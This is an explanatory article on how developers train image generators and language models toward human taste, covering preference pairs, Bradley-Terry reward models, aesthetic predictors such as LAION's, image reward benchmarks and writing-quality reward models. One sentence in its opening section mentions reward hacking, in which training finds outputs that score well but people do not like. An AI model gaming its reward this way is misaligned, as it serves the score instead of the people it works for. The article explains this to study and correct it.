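# Optimizing for Taste in Image Generators and Language Models

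## What does it mean to optimize for taste, and why compare images with text?

Image generators turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture, and language models turn a prompt into text. Developers train both on large collections of pictures or writing, then train them further on human judgements of which of two outputs is better. This later training affects usefulness and also matters of taste, such as how saturated the colours are or how a paragraph ends. Developers mostly use it to match what people like on average, and fitting the output to one person is an optional extra step.

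Suppose Ruth asks an image generator for a harbour at dawn and a language model for a 300-word story set there. Most people would pick a picture with a blazing sky and glittering water, but Ruth likes a grey one with a single boat and a lot of empty space. Most readers would choose a story full of smells and colours in which a father and son make up on the quay, but Ruth would rather have dry dialogue and no reconciliation. In both cases, personalized quality means output that Ruth prefers to what most people would choose. Finding it takes more effort with text, because she can look at four pictures together on one screen, but to compare two stories she has to read both.

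Her prompts mentioned neither skies nor endings, so something else had to determine them. In Midjourney's image generator, the combined taste of the user community generally filled such gaps, according to *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, The Decoder's report on the company's first test of a version fitted to each user.

### From choices to a trained generator

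The usual pipeline starts with preference pairs, where a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and chooses one. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar et al., 2025), a dataset of readers' choices between short literary texts, uses this format rather than finer rating scales, which could overload annotators. It also spares non-experts from explaining how they judge. But a choice between two outputs is narrow evidence. In *Epistemic calibration*, the engineer and writer Linus Lee compares it to choosing from a shop's wall of televisions, all at their most vivid settings. People tend to pick the brightest picture in a side-by-side comparison, but they wouldn't want every image to look like that.

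From the pairs the developer fits a preference reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score. (For pictures there are also aesthetic predictors, which score visual appeal without looking at the prompt.) The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

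P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two outputs. If the blazing harbour scores 2 and the grey one scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance that a person chooses the blazing one. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, since only the difference matters.

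Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by lowering the loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the blazing harbour scores 2 and the grey one scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when a rater chooses the blazing harbour and 1.31 when a rater chooses the grey one. Training on a choice of the grey harbour pushes the two scores closer together. Chung and colleagues used the same loss to train a separate reward model for each reader.

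Very different patterns of personal taste can produce the same 73%. A hundred people could each choose the blazing picture about three times in four, or 73 could always choose it while the other 27, including Ruth, never do. A reward model with no information about who is choosing learns the same scores in both cases, although in the second a model for each person could predict every choice.

Preference fine-tuning then changes the generator so that its outputs earn higher scores. The usual objective is expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

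E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is an output, π is the generator being trained, and π₀ is the generator before this training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under π to its probability under π₀, averaged over the outputs of π. It is zero when the two generators are identical. The penalty is necessary because a reward model only approximates human judgement. Without the penalty, training tends to find outputs that score well but that people do not like, which researchers call reward hacking.

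β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best generator under this objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model produces blazing and grey harbours equally often, with the scores above. At β = 1, the tuned model produces blazing harbours 73% of the time, which happens to match the split in people's choices. At β = 0.1, it produces about 22,000 blazing harbours for every grey one. Grey harbours nearly vanish from the output, even though more than a quarter of the choices went to the grey picture and the reward model contains no error.

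Real training seldom reaches this optimum, and some methods take shortcuts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. For images, a commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Ideas for benchmarking LLM creativity* describes training a scorer for aesthetic quality, then training the generator with a high score as a text label.

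To fit the result to Ruth, a developer has to replace the average person's judgement with hers. The most direct way is to train a personalized reward model on her choices alone. Chung and colleagues also review methods that mix several ready-made rewards in proportions that suit the user, add a learned summary of the user to a shared reward model's input, or put a few of the user's past choices into the language model's context.

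### How the two kinds of generator work

Most image generators have been diffusion models. In training, the developer takes a picture with its caption, adds random noise to the picture, from a faint grain to complete static, and trains a network to estimate the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure static, estimates the noise, removes part of it, and repeats this, often for tens of steps, while the prompt guides each estimate. The layout of the harbour emerges in the early steps and the ropes and ripples later, with all parts of the picture developing together. Different static gives a different harbour for the same prompt. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture and expand it into pixels at the end. Some newer generators build a picture piece by piece instead, much as a language model builds a text.

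A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The boat was", the probability might be 4% for "empty" and 3% for "gone". It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A 300-word story takes roughly 400 draws. The standard procedure never revises earlier tokens, so an opening that hints at a reconciliation makes one more likely at the end. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities, which makes the text more or less varied.

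Either way, the generator can produce many different outputs, and preference fine-tuning changes how likely each one is. Lee gives the example of waterfalls. If 2% of the waterfall photographs in the training data contain rainbows, then so do 2% of the waterfalls from a generator without preference tuning. This is an idealization, since real generators only approximate their data, but it gives a baseline for measuring what the tuning has changed.

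### Pairwise accuracy and kappa

Researchers test a reward model on preference pairs held out of training. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it picks the output the person chose, and guessing gives 50%. The figure depends on the pairs as well as the model, because a clean picture is easy to choose over a garbled one. Disagreement between people also limits accuracy. If people split 73 to 27 on every pair, a model with no information about who is choosing cannot be expected to do better than 73%. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee good output, because the reward model may predict Ruth's choices well while the generator produces nothing she would want to choose.

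Rater agreement is a matter of how often different people make the same choice. The plain percentage flatters the raters, since two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If Ruth and a neighbour agree on 70 pairs out of 100, and each chooses the left-hand output half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. If both choose the left-hand output 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68%, and the same 70% gives a kappa of only 0.06. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and negative values mean less than chance. Fleiss' kappa, which Chung and colleagues use, extends the measure to more than two raters. A low kappa does not show whether people have different tastes or choose carelessly.

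### Correctness, average appeal and one person's taste

A user may reject an image because a fisherman has six fingers, or because she asked for dawn and got noon. She may reject a story because a character's name changes halfway through, or because it is 900 words long when she asked for 300. Nearly everyone would object to these failures of correctness and prompt-following. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) collects separate preferences for different aspects of an image, including aesthetics and anatomical accuracy.

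Among outputs without such faults, some please more people than others. Most reward models aim for this average appeal, and *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* criticizes existing image reward models for doing so because they miss what is subjective in aesthetic judgement. Even a model that achieves average appeal can leave everyone a little dissatisfied. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) explains that merging the preferences of two groups with different tastes produces a blend that leans too weakly in either direction to make either group happy.

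One person's taste is another target, made up of shared taste, which other people also have, and private taste. A generator with high average appeal already serves the shared part, so personalization can improve on it only by serving the private part. A preference pair does not record which kind of taste, if either, led to the choice. If Ruth chooses one picture of a harbour because the other contains a six-fingered fisherman, a reward model can learn about hands from her choice, but not whether she likes grey skies. So a model could predict many of her choices correctly without having learned anything about her taste.

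### The claim that text is harder

The claim to check is that personalized quality is harder to get in text than in images. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, makes a similar claim in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*. He asks why AI can make beautiful images out of random noise but can't reliably turn a couple of bullet points into a few good sentences. However, he is discussing good writing in general, and a text he finds bland might suit another reader. Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, quotes a similarly general complaint from Jared Friedman of the startup investor Y Combinator, that models have become worse at writing as they have become better at code and mathematics. Both men also give a commercial reason, which is that the large developers prioritize coding over prose. If that were the only reason, it would mean that developers neglect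 good text, not that it is difficult to produce.

Others doubt that images and text differ in this respect. The LessWrong commenter with the image recipe expects it to work for prose, poetry and fiction too, given enough judgements from people with good taste. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that there is no single taste to learn in any medium. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* he complains that research on "preference learning" predicts mass popularity and hardly ever models an individual's preferences, and in *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025) he writes that intensive search and personalization together seem critical for getting generative models past mediocre output. But in a footnote to his LessWrong reply, he suggests that he may be getting better results than other people do from language models, though not from image generators, because the language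 models were trained on enough of his writing to recognize him and cater to him. This is a guess about one unusually well-documented writer, but it points to a possible advantage for text, since whatever a user writes is also evidence of how that user likes prose to sound.

Lambert's essay touches on three explanations people might give for a gap, each of which puts the obstacle at a different point in the pipeline. One is that prose takes longer to judge, which would slow the collection of pairs. He notes that good writing often takes longer to process, and since developers often pay annotators by the item, they have a reason to hurry past a rich or complicated answer. Wei makes a more general version of this point in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, an essay on why tasks that are easy to check are easier to train for. If Ruth needed five seconds to compare two pictures and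 a minute to compare two stories (invented figures), an hour of her time would yield 720 pairs of pictures but only 60 pairs of stories. If time is the whole obstacle, the gap should close when researchers compare equal numbers of pairs, and a couplet should be about as easy to personalize as a picture.

Readers may also agree with each other less than viewers do. Lambert thinks it likely that many users disagree about what good writing is. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, start from the hypothesis that genuine differences between readers largely account for the conflicting verdicts on AI fiction. If so, kappa should be lower for text than for images when the pairs are comparably difficult, and reward models trained on pooled choices should be less accurate for text. It is much less clear whether personalization should suffer. If readers have stable private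 tastes, personalizing a reward model can help more than it would if everyone liked the same thing. But other people's choices are then weaker evidence about Ruth's, so she has to supply more of her own. If each reader instead chooses erratically, a personalized model has little to learn from those choices. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by showing the same person the same pair more than once.

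Fine-tuning might instead be the obstacle. If preference training narrows what a model writes, the model may hardly ever produce the dry story without a reconciliation by the time anyone tries to fit it to Ruth's taste. Lambert holds that post-training, which includes preference training, squashes language models into a narrower style, and Friedman blames the reward signals that make models good at code. This narrowing is usually called mode collapse. *Generative AI mode collapse* gives the examples of language models that steer unrhymed poems towards rhyme and the recognizable "Midjourney look" in pictures. Narrowing can therefore explain a gap between the media only if text loses more variety than images do. If narrowing is the obstacle, models with little or no preference training should also be easier to fit to Ruth's taste, provided they can write a competent story.

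## How do models learn to score the appeal of an image?

Researchers first built aesthetic predictors mainly to sort photographs, years before anyone used them on image generators. The earliest systems measured features that photography manuals recommend, such as complementary colours or a subject placed a third of the way across the frame. *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis* (Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin, 2014) describes one that used 56 such measurements to separate beautiful pictures from ugly ones. It argues that no list of rules is complete, and that manuals don't show how often photographers follow each rule. The alternative was to collect people's ratings and train a general-purpose model to predict them.

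### Photo contests and the first neural predictors

The main source of ratings was AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis), a collection of about 255,000 photographs from DPChallenge, a website whose members enter themed contests and score each other's pictures from 1 to 10. Each photograph has between 78 and 549 votes, 210 on average. Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) kept every vote in AVA, not just the mean, because the mean hides disagreement. Among photographs with similar means, those with widely spread votes tended to be unconventional. An entry for a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46, near the middle of the scale, but its votes were very spread out. The comments suggest many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude.

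The votes also depend on the contest. Contests on despair, fear and pain had some of the lowest average scores, so a model trained on the raw votes may learn to give gloomy subjects low scores. Murray and colleagues warned that without this context, it is hard to know what a model trained on the votes measures.

Talebi and Milanfar (2017), in *NIMA*, trained neural networks to predict the whole distribution of votes. They took networks that other researchers had trained to recognize objects, and replaced the last layer with ten outputs, one for each possible score. The loss was the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become the other:

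EMD = ( (1/10) · Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|² )^(1/2)

Here P(k) is the share of voters who gave a score of k or lower, Q(k) is the network's prediction of that share, and the sum runs over the ten scores. If every voter gave a photograph 8, a prediction that everyone would give it 7 has a loss of 0.32, and a prediction of 2 has a loss of 0.77. An ordinary classification loss would penalize both mistakes equally.

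NIMA's best version correctly predicted whether a photograph's mean score was above or below 5 for 81.5% of test photographs. But a program that always answered "above 5" would be right more than half the time, because the average photograph scores about 5.5. The predicted means had a correlation of 0.64 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. NIMA was much worse at predicting how much people disagreed about a photograph, with a correlation of only 0.23 for the spread of the votes.

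### The LAION predictor and its taste

In December 2021 a programmer who posts as RiversHaveWings (2021) reported a much simpler method. It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and texts into embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers. CLIP's training gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. RiversHaveWings computed the embeddings of AVA's training photographs and fitted a linear regression to their mean ratings:

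score = w · e + b

Here e is the embedding, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The fit finds a single direction in the embedding space along which ratings rise. Moving a generated picture in that direction made it look more "aesthetic".

Christoph Schuhmann, who founded the non-profit LAION, used the same idea to build the most influential aesthetic predictor. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) trained a linear model on AVA, ratings of AI-generated pictures from the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) dataset, and ratings of logos. He also trained small networks with several layers, some of which predicted the ratings with slightly less error, but he kept the linear model because he thought its rankings looked best.

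LAION used the predictor to filter its collection of images from the web. Of the 2.37 billion images with English captions, about 600 million scored 5 or more, and the developers of Stable Diffusion, an early open image generator, trained its first version on them. Only 625,000 images, or about one in 3,800, scored 6.5 or more. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper on the whole collection, also lists the unfiltered English images as training data for Stable Diffusion. The generator therefore trained on low-scoring images too, but the filter gave high-scoring ones extra weight before anyone had collected preference pairs for it.

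Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined whose taste the predictor encodes. They ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 scored 6.5 or more. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Two printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, accounted for 55 of the 177. None of the museum's nearly 69,000 images of African, Oceanian, ancient American, Egyptian, Islamic, ancient West Asian, Greek and Roman works reached that score. In WikiArt, a collection of mostly western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s, 208 of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, a painter of realistic city scenes, scored 6.5 or more. Only one of Picasso's 762 pictures and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did.

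Taylor and colleagues interpret the museum results as an imperial gaze, meaning that the scores given to the world's art reflect white, western tastes. But the museum's departments differ in medium as well as culture. None of its 6,887 medieval works scored 6.5 or higher, and only one of its 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects did, so much of the gap may come from low scores for photographs of objects. The evidence for a bias towards realism is stronger, because that bias also appears among western paintings.

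Among LAION's images, those with captions that mention women scored 6.5 or higher more often than chance would predict, while those with captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people did so less often. The predictor takes only the image as input, so the difference must come from the kinds of images that have such captions.

The training data explains some of this. About 60% of the pictures were AVA photographs from 2012 or earlier, which may be why realistic images score so well. The SAC ratings came from 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87% of the ratings. SAC's documentation warns that its raters were mostly western and leaned towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. Eighteen volunteers rated the logos. Most pictures in SAC and the logo set had only one rating. Schuhmann also trained on AVA's average ratings, which discards the information about disagreement that Murray and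 colleagues had deliberately kept.

### Reward models that use the prompt

An aesthetic predictor scores only the image, so a picture of a harbour gets the same score whether the user asked for a harbour or a horse. Preference reward models also use the prompt. The best-known ones differ considerably in whose choices they were trained on.

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a data company, trained them with written guidelines and had inspectors check their work. For each prompt, the annotators rated four to nine images on match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them. A ranking of nine images contains 36 pairs, so 8,878 prompts yielded about 137,000 pairs. The ImageReward model is built on BLIP, a network pre-trained on images and captions, and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. It picked the preferred image in 65.1% of the test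 pairs, against 57.4% for the LAION predictor. More data helped only a little, since a version trained on 1,000 prompts already reached 63.1%.

For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues wanted choices from people who cared about the result, so they built a web app in which users typed their own prompts, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. They trained a reward model, PickScore, on 583,747 of these examples from 4,375 users. PickScore is a fine-tuned version of CLIP that computes one embedding for the prompt and one for the image, then multiplies them to get the score. In training, a tie counts as half a choice for each image.

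PickScore reached 70.5% on 500 test examples. Guessing scored 56.8% rather than 50%, because the measure gives half a point when either the user or the model, but not both, calls a tie. The LAION predictor scored the same as guessing. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because it beat their friends and coworkers, who scored 68.0%. But these people had not written the prompts and did not know what the users had in mind. The result therefore shows that PickScore predicts a user's choice slightly better than a stranger does, but not that it predicts the choice better than the user would.

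The Human Preference Score (HPS) series began in 2023 with a small dataset of users' choices among sets of four images. For *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), or HPSv2, hired annotators without art training ranked images that different generators had made from the same prompt, sometimes with a real photograph among them. This produced HPDv2, a dataset of 798,000 choices. The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) of 2024 used 918,000 choices by annotators and scores aesthetics, match with the prompt and quality of detail separately. HPSv2 and MPS are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports that they correctly predicted the annotators' choices in 83.3% and 83.5% of HPDv2's test pairs, respectively.

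Ma and colleagues, who built the reward model HPSv3, argue that older datasets contain too many images from outdated generators and no high-quality photographs to mark the top of the range. Their dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million pairs. It extends HPDv2 with images from newer generators, about 58,000 photographs from the internet, and choices made by Midjourney users on Discord. They selected the photographs by keeping the top 10% in each subject category according to an aesthetic predictor, apparently LAION's. If so, HPSv3's scores probably reflect some of the taste built into that predictor.

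For the pairs that did not come from Midjourney, between 9 and 19 annotators chose between the two images. These annotators first had to pass an exam. Twenty professional artists had judged 600 pairs, and a candidate had to match their verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. HPSv3 itself is built on Qwen2-VL, a language model with 7 billion parameters that also accepts images. Ma and colleagues report these pairwise accuracies, in percent:

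| Model | HPDv3 test | HPDv2 test | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| MPS | 64.3 | 83.5 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |

### How HPSv3 handles uncertain scores

Most reward models give each picture a single number. HPSv3 gives it a normal distribution, with a mean μ for how much people like the picture and a standard deviation σ for how uncertain that is. To get the probability that people prefer picture A to picture B, it averages the Bradley-Terry formula over all the scores that the two distributions allow:

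P(A preferred to B) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))), with rA drawn from N(μA, σA²) and rB from N(μB, σB²)

Suppose the blazing harbour's score has a mean of 3 and the grey one's has a mean of 1. If both standard deviations are 0, the ordinary formula applies and gives an 88% probability that someone chooses the blazing harbour. If both are 2, the grey harbour could easily score as high or higher, so the probability drops to about 73%.

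This matters when a rater makes the less likely choice, whether by mistake or because of unusual taste. With no uncertainty, choosing the grey harbour produces a loss of 2.13 and a strong push to bring the two means together. With both standard deviations at 2, the loss is 1.30 and the push is less than half as strong, so a stray label affects the means less. The uncertainty also raises the loss for the expected choice from 0.13 to 0.32. With these means, it lowers the average loss once raters choose the grey harbour about one time in five. Training therefore tends to increase σ for pictures whose results are hard to predict and keep it small for the rest.

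A model without σ can represent the same uncertainty only by moving the means closer together. But a picture has one mean for all its comparisons, so moving it also changes the picture's predicted odds against every other picture. A separate σ lets the network give a picture both a high average score and high uncertainty.

Modeling uncertainty has a small effect on accuracy. Because the normal distribution is symmetrical, the picture with the higher mean is always the more likely choice, whatever the two standard deviations are. The uncertainty can therefore improve the predicted choices only by helping the network learn better means during training. When Ma and colleagues used the ordinary loss instead, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.3% on HPDv3 and from 72.8% to 70.6% on Pick-a-Pic. The underlying network mattered far more. A version built on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL reached only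 66.3% on HPDv3, and one built on CLIP reached 63.5%.

σ is of limited use for personalization. A large σ for the grey harbour means that choices involving that image are hard to predict, but σ doesn't show that Ruth is one of the people who would choose it.

### Why a high accuracy can mislead

Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on pairs with annotator confidence above 95%. If confidence means the share of votes, only unanimous pairs remain, since even a vote of 18 to 1 falls just short. They also describe a 90% agreement threshold for the dataset as a whole. A pair that splits people 73 to 27, like the two harbours, would not qualify. The filter is meant to remove careless mistakes, and it does, but it also removes the pairs on which people's tastes differ, which matter most for personalization. A test on pairs filtered this way measures how well a model predicts near-consensus.

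This problem is older than image generators. A photo dataset called CUHK kept only the top and bottom 10% of 60,000 photographs by mean score. Marchesotti and colleagues note that models soon exceeded 90% accuracy on it, and that it no longer represented the range of pictures found in real applications.

The entry exam narrows the range of tastes further. Someone who agrees with the artists on 90% of pairs has about a 96% chance of matching at least 16 out of 20, but someone who agrees on 70% passes only about one time in four. An annotator could choose with perfect consistency and still fail, because the exam cannot distinguish unusual taste from carelessness. Xu and colleagues similarly drew ImageReward's test set from the annotators who agreed most with the researchers.

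Easy pairs also raise accuracy. Some pairs in HPDv2 compare a good generator with a much weaker one. In *Human Preference Score v2*, annotators agreed on 93% of choices between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the older generator GLIDE, but on only 66% of those between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the stronger DALL-E 2. The LAION predictor gets 76.8% on HPDv2 without seeing the prompt, more than ImageReward gets with it, so people's choices in that test must follow general appearance fairly closely. HPSv3's 85.4% on HPDv2 therefore doesn't show that it judges taste better than its 76.9% on HPDv3 suggests. Its 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic should probably be compared with the 56.8% that guessing scores on Kirstain and colleagues' measure, since the Pick-a-Pic column repeats several of their figures for older models.

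A model can also match people's verdicts while weighing the features of a picture differently. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* compared human raters with PickScore and with general-purpose models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PickScore's overall ratings correlated with people's at 0.50, and GPT-4o's at 0.46. People's overall ratings had little to do with whether the picture contained the objects in the prompt, but Claude's were strongly correlated with it. A reward model with this difference could do well on a test but misjudge appealing pictures that lack the requested objects and unappealing ones that contain them.

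### Old predictors on new images

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* tests several older models on PAM∃LA, a 2026 dataset of individual users' ratings of images from two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. In 51.1% of pairs, the LAION predictor picked the image that a given user rated higher, which is barely better than chance. ImageReward did so in 59.8% of pairs and HPSv3 in 64.3%.

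The LAION predictor did no better at predicting which image had the higher average rating, with 51.6%, so disagreement between users doesn't seem to explain the decline. Harder pairs more plausibly explain part of it. HPSv3 also does worse here than on its own test set, with 67.7% for average ratings, but the two tests differ in more than the age of the images. PAM∃LA's users rated each image by itself, and its subjects include art, fashion and graphic design, where tastes vary a lot. Still, HPSv3 is accurate enough on these images to be useful, while the LAION predictor does little better than chance.

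The LAION predictor's age is probably the main reason. It learned from contest photographs taken before 2013 and from AI images made in 2022, when many were visibly garbled. Recent generators make few such errors, so a predictor that mostly separates clean, realistic pictures from messy ones can do little to distinguish between their images. Stable Diffusion's developers also trained the model partly on images the predictor had selected. If later developers did the same, nearly all new images may have the features it rewards. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* also warns that outdated reward models may steer new generators back towards the flaws of old ones.

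An old score can still be useful for coarser comparisons, such as those between image generators. When Ma and colleagues ranked 11 generators by their average scores, the aesthetic predictor's ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with the human ranking, because errors on single pictures tend to cancel out over thousands of them. HPSv3's ranking reached 0.94. These correlations help a developer choose a generator, but Ruth is choosing between two pictures of a harbour, so the errors in their scores won't average out.

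### Reward models that write before they score

Some newer reward models can also take a description of what the user wants. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), published a few months after HPSv3, introduced two that handle text and video as well as images. Each takes a prompt, two outputs and a criterion in ordinary language. For the two harbour pictures, the criterion might be "prefer muted colours and empty space", and a different criterion could reverse the verdict.

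To train for this, Jin and colleagues took existing preference pairs and had GPT-4o write a criterion that favoured one of the two outputs, though not always the one people originally chose. Three other models then checked that the criterion supported the new label. This produced 69,000 pairs with criteria, which they added to 248,000 ordinary ones.

One of their two models uses the Bradley-Terry loss and returns only a score. The other writes a short critique of the outputs before giving its verdict. They trained this second model by reinforcement learning on only 3% of the data. Unlike a bare score, the critique lets a developer see, for example, that the model penalized a grey sky as "dull". However, the critique may not reflect what determined the verdict, and a well-argued critique can still end in the wrong choice.

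The model that returns only a score reached 73.7% on Jin and colleagues' own test when they left out ties, and 65.4% when they included them. These figures are averages over nine tasks, from answering questions to editing images, so they are a poor measure of how well the model judges pictures alone. Three doctoral students in computer science wrote the test's criteria and labelled the pairs, and the researchers discarded 15% of the remaining examples because the labels conflicted. This test, too, therefore leaves out some cases on which people disagree, although its labellers at least applied the same stated criterion.

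Written criteria require people to put their taste into words, which preference pairs do not. Ruth can probably ask for muted colours, but she may find it much harder to explain why she likes one picture of a grey harbour and not another. A model that relies on her description cannot learn that preference unless she also shows it some of her choices.

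## How do models learn to score the quality of writing?

Developers who want a scorer for prose usually start from an existing language model and use it in one of three ways.

The most common kind of scorer is a classifier. The developer replaces the language model's last layer, which computes the next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, then trains the network with the Bradley-Terry loss, as for images. A classifier scores each story separately, so its rankings are always consistent. If it scores Ruth's dry harbour story above the sentimental one, and the sentimental one above a ghost story, it also scores the dry story above the ghost story.

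A generative reward model keeps the language model's usual last layer and produces its answer as text. Given two stories, it writes "A" or "B" to pick the better one, either immediately or after some reasoning. The developer trains it on preference pairs. It can compare the stories directly, but its answer may change when their order changes, and among three stories it may choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

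The third option is to ask a general language model to judge the writing, without training it on preference pairs for the task. The developer only writes instructions, which may include criteria such as imagery or originality. Researchers call such a model a zero-shot judge.

Developers still disagree about which to use. *POLARIS* (2026), a method for training small models to write long stories, uses a general model with a detailed scoring guide. It avoids trained reward models partly because they can become less reliable as the writing model's output drifts from their training texts. *UniCreative* (2026) prefers a generative reward model that compares pairs, and argues that a score like 8 out of 10 means little without another text for comparison.

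### Correctness and length

Most reward models for text were built to train chat assistants. Someone comparing two answers to a tax question will usually choose the one that is correct and does what they asked. Raters agree about these differences, so a reward model lowers its loss most by learning to detect them. It learns less about style, which raters disagree about.

Length is another signal that models can easily learn. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction from prompts, and treated the story with more votes as the preferred one. Always choosing the longer story would have been right for 65% of the initial pairs, so they removed pairs until length did not predict the preferred story. A small classifier trained without this step strongly favoured longer stories, and its accuracy on the balanced test levelled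 off at 70%.

General reward models therefore do much worse on style than their usual test results suggest. Skywork-Reward, a classifier, scores 93% on RewardBench, a standard test that emphasizes safety, facts and following instructions. On a collection of judgements about writing quality, it scored only 60.5%, according to Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*

### WritingPreferenceBench

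In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure writing preferences that correctness and length don't explain. Twenty language models wrote texts in 51 categories, from poems and fairy tales to marketing emails and meeting minutes. A filter removed about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish and 1 meant formulaic. The researchers kept a pair of texts if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too different. Their dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

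Four classifiers averaged 52.7% across the two languages, and 14 zero-shot judges averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues conclude that ordinary reward models mostly detect errors. They also argue that judging style may require explicit reasoning, because generative reward models reached 81.8%.

But 81.8% is the English score of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two generative models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English. All three reason before they decide, and the weakest is about the same size as the best, so reasoning alone cannot explain the 25-point gap between them. The best classifier scored 62.6% in English, about the same as the second-best generative model. Random guessing on 1,200 pairs would rarely score above 53%, so this classifier had learned something relevant. Among the zero-shot judges, the best, Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7% in English without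 a special reasoning mode, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 48.1%.

The classifier average also has problems. One of the four models, AceMath-7B, was built for mathematics. Its English results are almost identical to those of the much larger Skywork-Gemma-2-27B. The overall score and seven of the eight genre scores match to the decimal, and the eighth differs by exactly one point. Two unrelated models are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one row is probably a copying error, which remains in the January 2026 version. Leaving out either row raises the average only to 53.5%, but one model's true English score remains unknown.

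Ying and colleagues also report that a model's score can vary widely between genres. AceMath, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the category had only 11 pairs. If so, one different verdict would change a score by about nine points, and some of the variation between genres is probably noise.

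The labels are also less reliable than the selection rules imply. Two out of three annotators always agree on which text is better unless some give both the same score, so the agreement rule excludes few pairs and the required score gap does most of the filtering. The researchers also did not fully match the lengths of the preferred and rejected texts. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although a few very long texts account for much of the difference, and the medians are 962 and 792. A scorer that favoured long texts may therefore have had an advantage.

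Finally, the annotators practised on shared examples and discussed their disagreements before they began scoring. This makes their scores more consistent but also trains them towards a common standard. That standard includes basic competence, since a score of 1 covers awkward word choice and even writing in the wrong language. WritingPreferenceBench therefore measures agreement with a trained panel's idea of good writing, which may differ from what Ruth or an average reader would enjoy.

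### Reddit votes

Classifiers can score well above chance when they are trained on stories. Fein and colleagues trained several on 43,827 of their Reddit pairs and tested them on 2,480 newer ones. The best classifier picked the more popular story in 78% of pairs, and the best generative reward model did about as well. The best zero-shot judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. The classifiers tested on WritingPreferenceBench, which scored near chance, had no comparable training on stories.

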